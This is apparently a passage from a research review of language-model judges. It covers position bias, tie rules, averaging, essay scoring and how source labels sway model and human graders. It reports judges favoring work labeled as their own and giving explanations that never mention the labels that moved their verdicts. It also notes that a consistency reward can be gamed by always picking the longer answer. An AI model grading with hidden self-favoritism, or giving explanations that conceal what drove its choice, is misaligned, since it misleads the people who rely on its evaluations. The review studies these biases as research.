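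Agreement rose for every judge on MT-Bench and fell for every judge on LLMBar. The gains on MT-Bench are weak evidence because only Gemini 2.5 Flash's was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), and it lost significance after correction for the 20 comparisons Soumik made. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs can reliably reveal only changes of about four to five points or more, so the smaller gains could be chance. On LLMBar, the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stayed significant after correction. Soumik reports losses of 3 to 13 points in his text but 1.5 to 11.1 in his table of results.

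He concludes that position swapping hurts on test sets where one answer is unambiguously better, because it discards correct verdicts, and he advises against using it there. The derivation supports only the narrower conclusion that it hurts to record a tie on a pair that can't be a tie and then score that tie as wrong. With half a point for each tie, his five judges would have scored about the same on LLMBar as they did with one call, and averaging might have raised their scores.

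If each judge's loss on LLMBar were *q*/2, its flip rate would be twice its loss, or about 22% for GPT-4o, 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for Llama 3.3 70B, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These estimates are rough because they assume that each judge's single call was right on half of the pairs where its verdict flipped, and they ignore any ties it called in the baseline.

### Why the tie rule can help on human preferences

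MT-Bench differs from LLMBar in that people called a tie on 97 of the 400 comparisons Soumik sampled (24%). On these pairs, a single call that names a winner is always wrong, but the tie rule can be right.

The derivation extends to this case. Let *t* be the share of flipping pairs that people labelled a tie. A single call matches the human label on half of the remaining flipping pairs, or (1 − *t*)/2 of all flipping pairs, while the tie rule matches it on *t*. The tie rule therefore changes agreement by *q*(3*t* − 1)/2, so it raises agreement only if *t* is above one third. If people had labelled 24% of flipping pairs ties, as in the rest of the sample, the rule would have lowered agreement. It can help only if judges flip disproportionately on pairs that people also find hard to separate.

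The published counts suggest that they do. Llama 3.3 70B called 14 ties in the baseline and 67 under the tie rule, an increase of 53. In Soumik's significance test, 26 verdicts went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. If the first of the two calls repeated the baseline verdicts, all 26 must be pairs that people had called ties, which makes *t* 49%. The other 27 new ties would then be on pairs where people had picked a winner. The baseline had been right on 14 of those, close to the half that the derivation assumes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same accounting gives 42 new ties, 19 of them (45%) on pairs that people had called ties.

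Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain, 4.7 points, but the tie rule may not account for all of it. The judge called 34 more ties under the rule, yet 43 of its verdicts went from right to wrong or wrong to right. If the first call had repeated the baseline, only the verdicts that became ties could have changed, so some must have changed for another reason, such as random variation between runs.

A judge can also agree with human ties without any swapping, by calling ties itself, but its ties may not match the human ones. Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 ties this way, nearly as many as the human labellers, but still had the lowest agreement of the five judges, evidently because it called many of them on the wrong pairs.

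### Averaging before choosing a winner

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared two ways of combining the same pair of calls. The first takes a verdict from each order and scores contradictory verdicts as a tie worth half a point. The second averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders and then picks a winner. If both orders favor the same answer, both methods choose it, so any difference in accuracy comes from pairs on which the orders disagree. In terms of the derivation, that difference is an estimate of *q*(*r* − ½).

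The study used RewardBench and the MT-Bench comparisons on which human labellers unanimously preferred one answer, so no label was a tie. When the prompt let the judge call a tie, averaging first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Because ties earn half credit, a gain that large means the other method left at least about a third of the pairs tied. GPT-4o, a more consistent judge, gained only 0.3 points, from 88.1% to 88.4%.

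Results for each part of RewardBench show when averaging helps. The judges wrote a short explanation and then had to pick a winner. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy from combining finished verdicts, and the second is the accuracy from averaging probabilities.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9 → 96.2 | 76.4 → 76.6 | 91.4 → 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 → 90.5 | 52.3 → 50.0 | 75.6 → 78.3 |
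| Mistral-7B | 51.0 → 79.5 | 51.0 → 39.3 | 61.0 → 63.8 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 55.6 → 90.5 | 51.0 → 44.3 | 65.3 → 69.8 |

Mistral-7B scored 51.0% on both chat sets when the two verdicts were finished before the program combined them, almost what a judge would get by always picking the same slot. Averaging revealed a preference that had been hidden by its bias toward one slot. On the ordinary chat pairs, the preference was mostly for the right answer, and accuracy rose by 28.5 points. On Chat Hard, which includes LLMBar pairs with a polished but wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11.7 points because the judge preferred the more polished answer and made that mistake more consistently once the noise from the slot was removed. A fall that large means *r* can't be above 0.38.

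Averaging helped all four judges on the reasoning pairs, whose labels are closest to ground truth, but by only 1.6 to 4.5 points. The large gains were on chat pairs, whose labels mostly record preferences.

For small judges, the effect of averaging also depended on whether they were asked for an explanation. On MT-Bench, averaging raised Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained to grade, from 51.5% to 75.4% with an explanation, but lowered it from 43.0% to 33.4%, well below chance, without one. Before averaging, a team should therefore check on some labelled pairs that *r* is above one half for its own judge and prompt.

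When a program averages two contradictory verdicts and then declares a winner, it drops the disagreement between them and can make the judge look more certain than it is. The study measured this with the mean squared error between the judge's prediction and the label. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, the error was 0.240 with split verdicts left as ties and 0.265 with a forced winner, although the forced winner was right far more often. Keeping the averaged preference as a number kept the high accuracy and lowered the error to 0.222. A program that passes verdicts on to a ranking or a training process can keep that number and choose a winner only at the end.

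### Essay scoring

The tie rule matters less when a program combines many comparisons into one score per item. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had language models grade student essays by comparing them in pairs. They sampled 5,000 pairs and ran the judge on each pair in both orders. They labeled a pair 1 or 0 if the two verdicts agreed and 0.5 if they contradicted each other. They then trained a small neural network to score each essay so that differences between scores predicted the labels, and rescaled the scores to the range that human markers had used.

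They measured agreement with human markers by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. They used two collections, ASAP (school essays) and TOEFL11 (essays by English learners). The table gives the flip rate and the change in kappa from adding the second order and the tie rule.

| Judge | Flip rate, ASAP | Change in kappa, ASAP | Flip rate, TOEFL11 | Change in kappa, TOEFL11 |
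|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | +0.006 | 51.4% | +0.026 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | +0.005 | 39.0% | +0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | +0.009 | 23.8% | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | −0.003 | 10.5% | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | +0.004 | 17.0% | −0.003 |

The two clear gains are both on TOEFL11, for the judges that flipped their verdicts most often. Shibata and Miyamura conclude that the correction works best for such judges, although on ASAP the gain hardly changes with the flip rate. Even for Mistral-7B, which changed more than half of its verdicts on TOEFL11, the correction raised kappa only from 0.510 to 0.536.

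The derivation predicts small effects here. A label of 0.5 gives each essay half credit, which trains the network to score them about equally and does no harm. Without the second call, a pair whose verdict flips with the order gets a label that is right half the time. Because the ordered pairs were sampled at random, position helped each essay about as often as it hurt it, and the errors partly canceled over many comparisons. The second call removes some of this noise but adds no information about which essay is better.

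### Early corrections and training for consistency

The basic procedures date from 2023. Zheng and colleagues used the tie rule. Wang and colleagues had the judge write its reasons before scoring, sampled several responses in each order, and averaged all the scores. They also had people judge the comparisons where the scores disagreed most, an early form of the escalation described above. Their judges were ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the gains they reported are weak evidence about current models.

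PORTIA, a 2023 method from the paper *Split and Merge*, cut both answers into segments and placed segments with similar content near each other in the prompt. The judge then compared the answers piece by piece instead of reading one whole answer before the other. The method made prompts more complicated, and it has become less necessary with longer context windows and stronger judges.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) corrected for answer order during training. They fine-tuned open models to grade, and in some training examples they swapped the two answers along with their scores. This teaches the model that an answer's position is unrelated to its quality. Without the swaps, the model can learn any imbalance in the data, such as a tendency for the better answer to come first.

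Developers can also reward consistency when they train a judge by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each output. If the judge is rewarded whenever its two verdicts agree, it can earn the full reward by always preferring the longer answer. If it is rewarded only when both verdicts are correct, that strategy earns the reward only when the longer answer is better. A judge that always picks the answer shown first would earn nothing under either rule, but it would earn half the possible reward if each verdict were scored separately. Rewarding only correct verdicts requires labels for the right answers, and the reward can only be as accurate as those labels.

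Feng and colleagues used their set of hard pairs to compare six fine-tuned judges with their base models. Five of the six flipped less often. M-Prometheus-7B's flip rate fell from 0.815 to 0.528, and Skywork-Critic's fell from 0.573 to 0.440, the lowest of the six. JudgeLRM-3B's rose from 0.687 to 0.757. Feng and colleagues suspect that it learned flawed patterns from its training data, and that the larger JudgeLRM-7B, which improved, handled the same data better. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of swapped pairs from that of the rest of the training.

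Prompts can reduce flips too. In the same study, a judge had 16.1% fewer flips when it wrote one set of grading criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question. When Soumik combined the tie rule with written reasoning and a five-part rubric, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell to 12%, from 33% under the plain tie rule. Its agreement with people rose to 69.5%, from 58.0% with a single basic call. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single call had already raised agreement to 65.2%, so most of the gain came from the prompt.

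Fewer flips don't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Among the 13 general-purpose judges that Feng and colleagues tested, those with lower flip rates tended to make fewer errors. The rank correlation between flip rate and errors was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench. But a more capable model is likely to do better on both measures, so a correlation across different judges doesn't establish that training a given judge to be consistent would make it more accurate. Getting a judge to stop flipping on some pairs raises its expected accuracy only if it settles on the right answer more than half the time, which is the same condition that averaging has to meet.

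### What the second call costs

Grading in both orders doubles the number of calls, however the program combines the verdicts, but the added cost is often small. Feng and colleagues put the cost of the 19,500 judgments in one of their two test sets, with every pair graded in both orders, at under $7 with an inexpensive commercial model. They estimate that human annotators would take 100 days to do the same work, at a cost of about $82,000. The choice of judge can affect the cost more than the second call does. Soumik estimates that grading in both orders with the combined prompt costs about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

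However, a second call isn't always the best use of the money. For all five of Soumik's judges, a single call with written reasoning scored 4.5 to 17 points higher on LLMBar than the plain tie rule. On MT-Bench, the tie rule scored higher for four of the five, but by less than three points each time.

A team estimating how often model X beats model Y can instead spend the extra calls on new questions. Suppose X wins on 64% of questions in both orders, loses on 16% in both, and the verdict flips on 20%. Grading 100 questions in both orders, counting each flip as half a win, gives a win rate with a standard error of about 3.8 points. Grading 200 different questions once each, in random order, takes the same number of calls and gives a standard error of about 3.1 points. At this win rate, grading in both orders is more precise for the same number of calls only if the verdict flips on more than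 38% of questions. Shibata and Miyamura likewise found that kappa rose as they added more essay pairs.

This calculation ignores the cost of producing answers to the new questions, and it doesn't apply when the set of questions is fixed, as with the 80 in MT-Bench. It also doesn't help when each verdict matters individually, such as when a program uses a judge to choose which answer to send to a user. A team that grades in random order also can't measure its judge's flip rate. Grading a sample of a few hundred pairs in both orders would let the team estimate *q*, and also *r* if the sample has labels. Those two numbers determine how much a second call could gain on the remaining pairs.

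## What source labels do to model judges

Grading in both orders doesn't correct for a source label, because the label moves with its answer. A judge that favors text marked "written by an expert" will favor it in both calls, so averaging the calls keeps the whole effect. In the log-odds model, the label changes *m*, the judge's preference between the two answers, but not *b*, the position bias. To measure how much of *m* comes from the label, an experimenter has to change the label and keep the text the same.

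### Isolating the label

True labels alone can't isolate a label's effect on a judge's grades, because the writing changes whenever the label does. Experimenters therefore also use false labels, with blind grades of the same text as a baseline. Without that baseline, they can't tell whether a gap in grades between two labels comes from a boost to one or a penalty to the other.

Adding any sentence to a prompt might change a few verdicts, whatever the sentence means. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured this with a control in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* They told the judge that one of the two assistants identified as female, as a refugee or as a member of some other group, and in the control as a software engineer. Their judges were seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no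 text. The group labels changed no more verdicts than the control did, so their small effect probably came from the extra sentence.

### Ten judges and 300 sets of story constraints

Text written by a model has that model's style, so a judge may recognize its own work even under a false label. To avoid this, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models received the same list of 200 story constraints, each a sentence describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times, producing 300 sets. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier matched sets to the models that chose them 51% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

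The same ten models then graded all 300 sets blind, three times each. They scored each set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the constraints depend on one another, and whether the story is worth telling. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated its sets among the best.

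To separate favoritism from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that controls for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's sets. Self-preference across the ten judges was 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent values, so they hardly distinguished one set from another. Without them, self-preference fell to 0.003 points. This may be because a judge that gives every set nearly the same score will overrate weak sets, including its own if they are weak.

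Dropping judges after seeing their scores is open to objection, so Chae and colleagues also estimated self-preference with all ten judges, letting it vary by judge. The estimate stayed at 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44. That is consistent with no self-preference on average, but also with a fairly large amount.

In the second experiment, each judge received 40 pairs of sets, one of its own and one by another model, chosen so that its blind scores for the two were nearly equal. It scored one set at a time. The prompt attributed each set either to the judge, as "your own selection", or to "another language model", truly in half of the cases and falsely in the other half. It never named a model. The average scores were:

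| Label shown | The judge made the set | Another model made the set |
|---|---|---|
| "your own selection" | 4.92 | 4.91 |
| "another language model" | 4.50 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the true maker changed it by 0.02. All ten judges scored sets labeled as their own above sets labeled as another maker's. The next table compares each judge's labeled and blind scores for the same sets. Its second column gives the raw gap from the first experiment.

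| Judge | Own sets minus others', blind | Change with self-label | Change with other-label | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
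| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges raised self-labeled sets and lowered other-labeled ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised self-labeled sets, and GPT-5.5 only lowered other-labeled ones. Averaged over the ten judges, the self-label added about 0.15 points and the other-label subtracted about 0.28, so roughly two thirds of the gap is a penalty for other models. This split is less certain than the gap itself because the labeled prompt differed from the blind one in another way. It also said that the maker had chosen the constraints as the most useful for writing a story, which could have moved scores under either label.

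No set has a correct score, so the experiment can show bias but not lost accuracy. In a ranking that mixes the two labels, a label effect of 0.43 can reverse the order of two sets whose blind scores differ by less than that. If every set carried the same label, the shift would apply to all of them and mostly cancel out.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled experiment on 90 research proposals written by the ten models and then rewritten by another model to even out the style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12, so the judges were not simply inflating every score for their own work. The effect on the overall score was smaller than in the story task, at about 2% of the scale's range compared with 7%.

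### The judge's own earlier turn

A prompt can implicitly mark an answer as the judge's own. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. If a program has a model answer a question and then grade that answer in the same conversation, the answer appears in a turn marked as the model's.

An experimenter could measure the effect of placing an answer in the judge's own turn by showing the same answer in two places, once as the judge's earlier turn and once as a quotation in the user's message. Putting another model's answer in the judge's turn would be equivalent to a false self-label. Chae and colleagues' prompt said that the judge had made the selection earlier, but it put the selection itself in the user's message, and they list signals from the interface among the cues they didn't test. In their study, a bare claim of authorship was enough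 to change scores, so the turn probably has some effect too, but their result gives no estimate of its size. The turn might have a stronger effect than the claim, because the judge also sees the request that it supposedly answered, and grading the answer harshly would mean contradicting itself.

This matters most in self-refinement, where a model criticizes and rewrites its own drafts. Chae and colleagues cite *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, for the finding that self-preference grows during this process.

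### Real model names

A real model name carries a reputation, which complicates the results of *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025). Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then chose the best post for each title without names, with the true names, and with the names rotated in two different ways.

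Claude voted for its own posts 46.7% of the time with no names, 60% under the name Claude, 54.2% under the name ChatGPT and 18.5% under the name Gemini. Gemini voted for its own posts 45.3% of the time with no names, 51.4% under the name Claude and 11.3% under its own name. ChatGPT also voted for its own posts slightly less often under its true name, 44.7% against 50%.

So labeling work with a judge's own name doesn't have the same effect as calling it "your own selection". Gemini penalized the name Gemini, whereas in the story task a later Gemini model raised its scores for sets described as its own. The name's reputation may have outweighed any self-preference, or Gemini may not have recognized the name as its own. Saraf and colleagues also claim that, under one of the false rotations, judges favored posts they believed to be their own, but the two vote shares they cite don't support this,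 because both are for posts labeled with another model's name.

The votes exaggerate the effect of any single name. The three posts compete for one vote and all the names change at once, so when Claude's posts carried the name Gemini, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Claude. Part of the fall to 18.5% therefore came from the better label on ChatGPT's posts. When the judges instead scored coherence, informativeness and conciseness, no label moved a score by more than 12 percentage points. The direction of these results is more credible than their size, because they come from only ten titles and have no significance tests.

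### Famous names on the worse answer

To measure how much accuracy a judge loses because of labels, an experiment needs pairs in which the better answer is known before labels are added. CALM, a 2025 benchmark of twelve judge biases by Ye and colleagues, includes a test that replaces "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names. Lukassen and colleagues reran it in October 2026 on 439 pairs. They put the name of a strong current model, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5, on the worse answer and the name of an old or weak model, such as Llama-2-7B, on the better one. A judge swayed by reputation will therefore lose accuracy.

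They also sent each unlabeled prompt twice, counted the verdicts that changed between the two runs, and subtracted that number. The table gives the result for all seven language models and for the two typed decision models that the names affected most.

| Judge | Verdicts changed beyond chance, per 100 | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | +1 |
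| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 | +3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | −10 |
| Kev 4B (typed) | 15 | −13 |
| Tev1 4B (typed) | 21 | −13 |

Lukassen and colleagues count a judge as biased only if the 95% interval for its excess changes lies entirely above 5 in 100. By that rule, names bias none of the five language models from 2026 and three of the eight typed models. The rule is too lenient on Claude Haiku 5.5. Its verdict changed on about 15 pairs in 100 and its accuracy fell by 10 points, so about 12 or 13 of those verdicts moved toward the famous name and only 2 or 3 away from it. Random changes would have split more evenly. Names changed nearly as many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, but in both directions, so its accuracy hardly changed.

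The four other models from 2026 lost at most a point, but their prompt told them not to favor particular names, and they might do worse without that instruction. The accuracy figures are also imperfect because they measure how often a model picks the answer marked as preferred in a preference dataset, and Lukassen and colleagues note that some of the rejected answers may be just as good.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect ratings of comments' logical soundness, a judgment closer to ground truth. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments as human participants, using the same five-point scale and instructions about the labels. According to the paper's subtitle, the labels biased the people more than the models.

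### Labels that the judge doesn't mention

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether a judge's written explanation reveals that a label affected its verdict. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 pairs of human-written texts, half of them Reddit answers from the ELI5 dataset and half short stories. A sentence with each text attributed it to a human author, a language model or an unknown source, and the researchers then swapped the two sentences in each pair. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose a text when it carried the first label in each comparison rather than the second.

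| Texts and judge | Human over Unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, GPT-4o | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Explanations, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Half of these figures are 5 or less. With 100 pairs, a net change of five verdicts could be chance even if every change went the same way. But all twelve point in the same direction, and the largest are well beyond chance. GPT-4o also compared explanations attributed to a "human expert in the field" with ones attributed to an unknown source, and the expert label gave an 18-point advantage. There was no blind condition, so the results can't show whether the "human" label helps a story or the "LLM" label hurts it.

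None of the explanations mentioned a label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges. In nearly every case, they mentioned the author label in at most 2% of their explanations, and usually in none.

When a source label has little effect, a judge's failure to mention it is only weak evidence that its explanations omit real influences. If swapping the labels changes the verdict on 5 pairs in 100, a judge that always disclosed their influence would need to mention them in only a few percent of its explanations. The evidence is stronger for labels that gave a date. When one story was labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but its explanations never mentioned them. Judges that did mention the dates were still influenced by them. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B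 referred to the date in 46% and 57% of their verdicts on the ELI5 explanations, and their choices shifted by 37 and 32 points.

The output format probably contributed. Both studies asked for the chosen answer followed by a reason, so the judge had already chosen when it wrote its reason. Lukassen and colleagues asked for the explanation before the verdict. In an example they print, the prompt falsely claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the claim and dismissed it. That is a single case about popularity rather than authorship. Until there is better evidence, a team can't find label effects by reading explanations and has to swap the labels and count the changed verdicts.

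### Labels as honest evidence

A source label can make a grader more accurate, since a grader that favors answers from a usually correct model will often be right. The gain can be considerable when the grader can't check the answers itself.

Suppose that exactly one answer in each pair is right, and that the better-known model gives the right answer 70% of the time. On half of the pairs the judge can see the mistake, and it chooses correctly 95% of the time. On the other half it is close to guessing, at 55%. Without source labels, its overall accuracy is 75%. If it sees the labels and picks the better-known model's answer on every hard pair, and that model is also right 70% of the time on those pairs, its overall accuracy rises to 82.5%.

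Showing the same judge the models' names makes it worse at comparing the two models, although more of its verdicts are right. The better-known model deserves a win rate of 70%. Blind grading gives it 60%, because the judge is nearly guessing on the hard pairs and splits them almost evenly. Grading by name gives it 84%, because the judge picks it in every hard pair. The blind result is therefore 10 points too low, and the labeled result is 14 points too high. A program choosing which answer to send to a user might reasonably use the name, but using it to test whether the better-known model deserves its reputation would be circular.

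This defense works only if judges give labels the weight they deserve, and the story experiment suggests they don't. A judge has some reason to favor sets labeled "your own selection" if its own sets are better than average. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap between labels, 0.65 points, even though it scored its own sets 0.90 points below other models' when it graded them blind. Grok 4.3 also scored its own sets lower when blind, yet it gave higher scores to sets labeled as its own. Most judges rated GPT-5.5's sets among the best, but its gap was only half as large as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's.

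The blog post results give the defense more support. Even without names, the other two judges chose Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of the time, so a low opinion of posts labeled Gemini was consistent with their blind verdicts. Some of the shift that Saraf and colleagues call bias could be a reasonable inference from a false label that the experimenters had attached.

Models also rely on sources when they answer questions. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts, some with a source and some without. Nine of the 13 preferred facts attributed to an institution even when the instructions didn't mention sources. The preference was stronger when the instructions did mention them, so drawing attention to a label seems to increase its effect. Preferring an institution's figure makes sense when nothing else separates two figures, but a grader can usually check the answer itself.

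Naming a source can also count against an answer. Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs. The typical language model from 2026 picked the better answer 67% of the time before the change, 89% when the citation was on the worse answer, and 31% when it was on the better one. The judges were marking down whichever answer had a citation. That may have been sound judgment, since the citations were fake and some were implausible, and only a test with real citations could settle the question.

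A team can use a model's reputation without showing the judge its name. It can grade blind, estimate each model's accuracy from checked answers, and add the log odds of that accuracy to the judge's log odds for each pair. A model that is right 70% of the time would add log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of its answer. This weight comes from measured accuracy, and the team can leave it out when comparing the models.

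## What human graders do when they know who wrote the answer

People, like model judges, grade the same text differently when its label changes. Most recent experiments test whether it matters if the author is a person or an AI system, and nearly all measure preference. Studies of people who mark student work or assess patients are mostly older, but they provide more evidence on whether labels make verdicts less accurate.

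### Labels that name a human or an AI author

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, paid crowd workers to compare human writing with text from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model, all now old. In three separate tasks, workers chose the more readable of a Wikipedia introduction and its AI rephrasing, the better of two news summaries, or the stronger of two persuasive passages. Each task had 600 pairs, and three workers judged each pair under each of three conditions: no labels, true labels and swapped labels.

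Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the same three conditions for literary style. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one short story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin picked 30 of them, had GPT-4 write its own version of each, and asked 556 people which version better matched the named style. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text. The first three rows come from Zhu and colleagues' tasks.

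| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Gap between true and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |
| Literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text in all four tasks. With true labels, they preferred the human text in the first three and split almost evenly on literary style. Each labelled pair carried both labels at once, so neither experiment can show how much of the shift comes from liking the "human" label and how much from disliking the "AI" label, even though the blind figures lie near the middle of each range.

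Haverals and Martin gave the same test to 13 language models. Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. *Label Over Logic?* reported that labels swayed people more than models in ratings of logical soundness, so which group is more easily swayed may depend on the task.

Some of the 13.7 points may also come from respect for a famous author, because the human label named Queneau and his translator while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar effect, but only with models as graders.

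The gaps in Zhu and colleagues' tasks are more than twice as large as the gap for literary style. In the literary task, people could look for specific features, such as Cockney spelling or a rhyme scheme. The crowd workers, who were paid 42 to 60 cents per task, were choosing between short passages that they rated almost equally when blind, so the label may have been the easiest basis for a choice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

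### Readers who see one text

Readers who rate a single text react less to its label. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a preregistered experiment whose hypotheses and analysis plan were recorded in advance, found no statistically significant effect of the label on ratings. Each of 254 readers rated one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, an AI author's name or no author line. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI name and 4.37 with no author line.

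A much larger set of experiments did find an effect. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, using writing produced with ChatGPT. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, from Michigan Ross, reports that ratings were 6.2% lower on average when readers learned that AI was involved. Changing the story's point of view, making the AI seem more human, and presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the drop in ratings.

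The two results are compatible. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the AI name scored about 4% below the human name, which is not much smaller than the 6.2% penalty that Raj, Berg and Seamans measured. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 would be about 0.29 points. With roughly 80 readers per label and the spread of ratings they report, Todasco and Cesare had only about a one in four chance of detecting a gap of that size. They would have needed about 370 readers per label for an 80% chance. The 95% interval for the human name's lead over the AI name runs from about −0.24 to 0.64 points, so it includes both no penalty and a 6.2% penalty. Todasco and Cesare say that their design could detect only medium-sized effects.

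They also excluded 43 of their 300 recruits who could not recall which author the label had named. This was most common among readers who saw one of the stories under the human name (27%, against 12% elsewhere). Excluding people after they have seen different labels can make the remaining groups differ in other ways, and it's unclear whether that raised or lowered the gap here.

A small difference in ratings can also produce a large difference in votes. Suppose a reader rates two equally good stories, and the ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points each, as in Todasco and Cesare's data. If the human label adds 0.29 points, the story with that label wins about 56% of direct comparisons. Swapping the labels would move the vote by about 12 percentage points, close to the 13.7 that Haverals and Martin measured. This rough calculation suggests that the number of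 readers and the choice between rating one text and comparing two could explain why one experiment found an effect and the other didn't. These differences don't explain the 32 to 37 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues' tasks.

The average also depends on who takes part. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers who were less positive about AI were less willing to recommend a story under the AI name than under the human name, while readers who were more positive showed little or no penalty. The average could also change as people get used to AI writing.

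The label strongly affected how much work readers thought had gone into a story. They estimated that stories under the human name took 148 minutes to write and those under the AI name took 6. Within each group, readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. A grader who gives credit for effort would therefore probably be more affected by the label than one who judges only the text.

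### A rule that graders can check

Most of the texts in these experiments have no right answer, but one of the 30 styles, the lipogram, does. A lipogram avoids a chosen letter, here "e". The translation of Queneau's version follows this rule and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times, so a grader who applies the rule should choose Queneau's.

With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, which broke the rule. When the labels falsely credited it to a human, 6 of 33 did. The drop could be chance with so few people, but there is no sign that the false label helped GPT-4's version. Language models chose it more often under the false labels, in 23 of 36 choices compared with 11 of 38 under the true ones. A single item can't establish that a checkable rule protects human graders from labels, but that would fit part of the evidence from medicine discussed below.

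### Marking student work

Teachers usually know whose work they are marking. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses from 20 experiments with 1,935 graders. In each experiment, graders learned something about a student besides the quality of the work being graded, such as ethnic background, physical appearance or poor earlier work. Overall, average grades differed by 0.36 standard deviations (*g* = 0.36) depending on what graders had been told. On a 100-mark exam with a standard deviation of 11 marks, that is a difference of about 4 marks.

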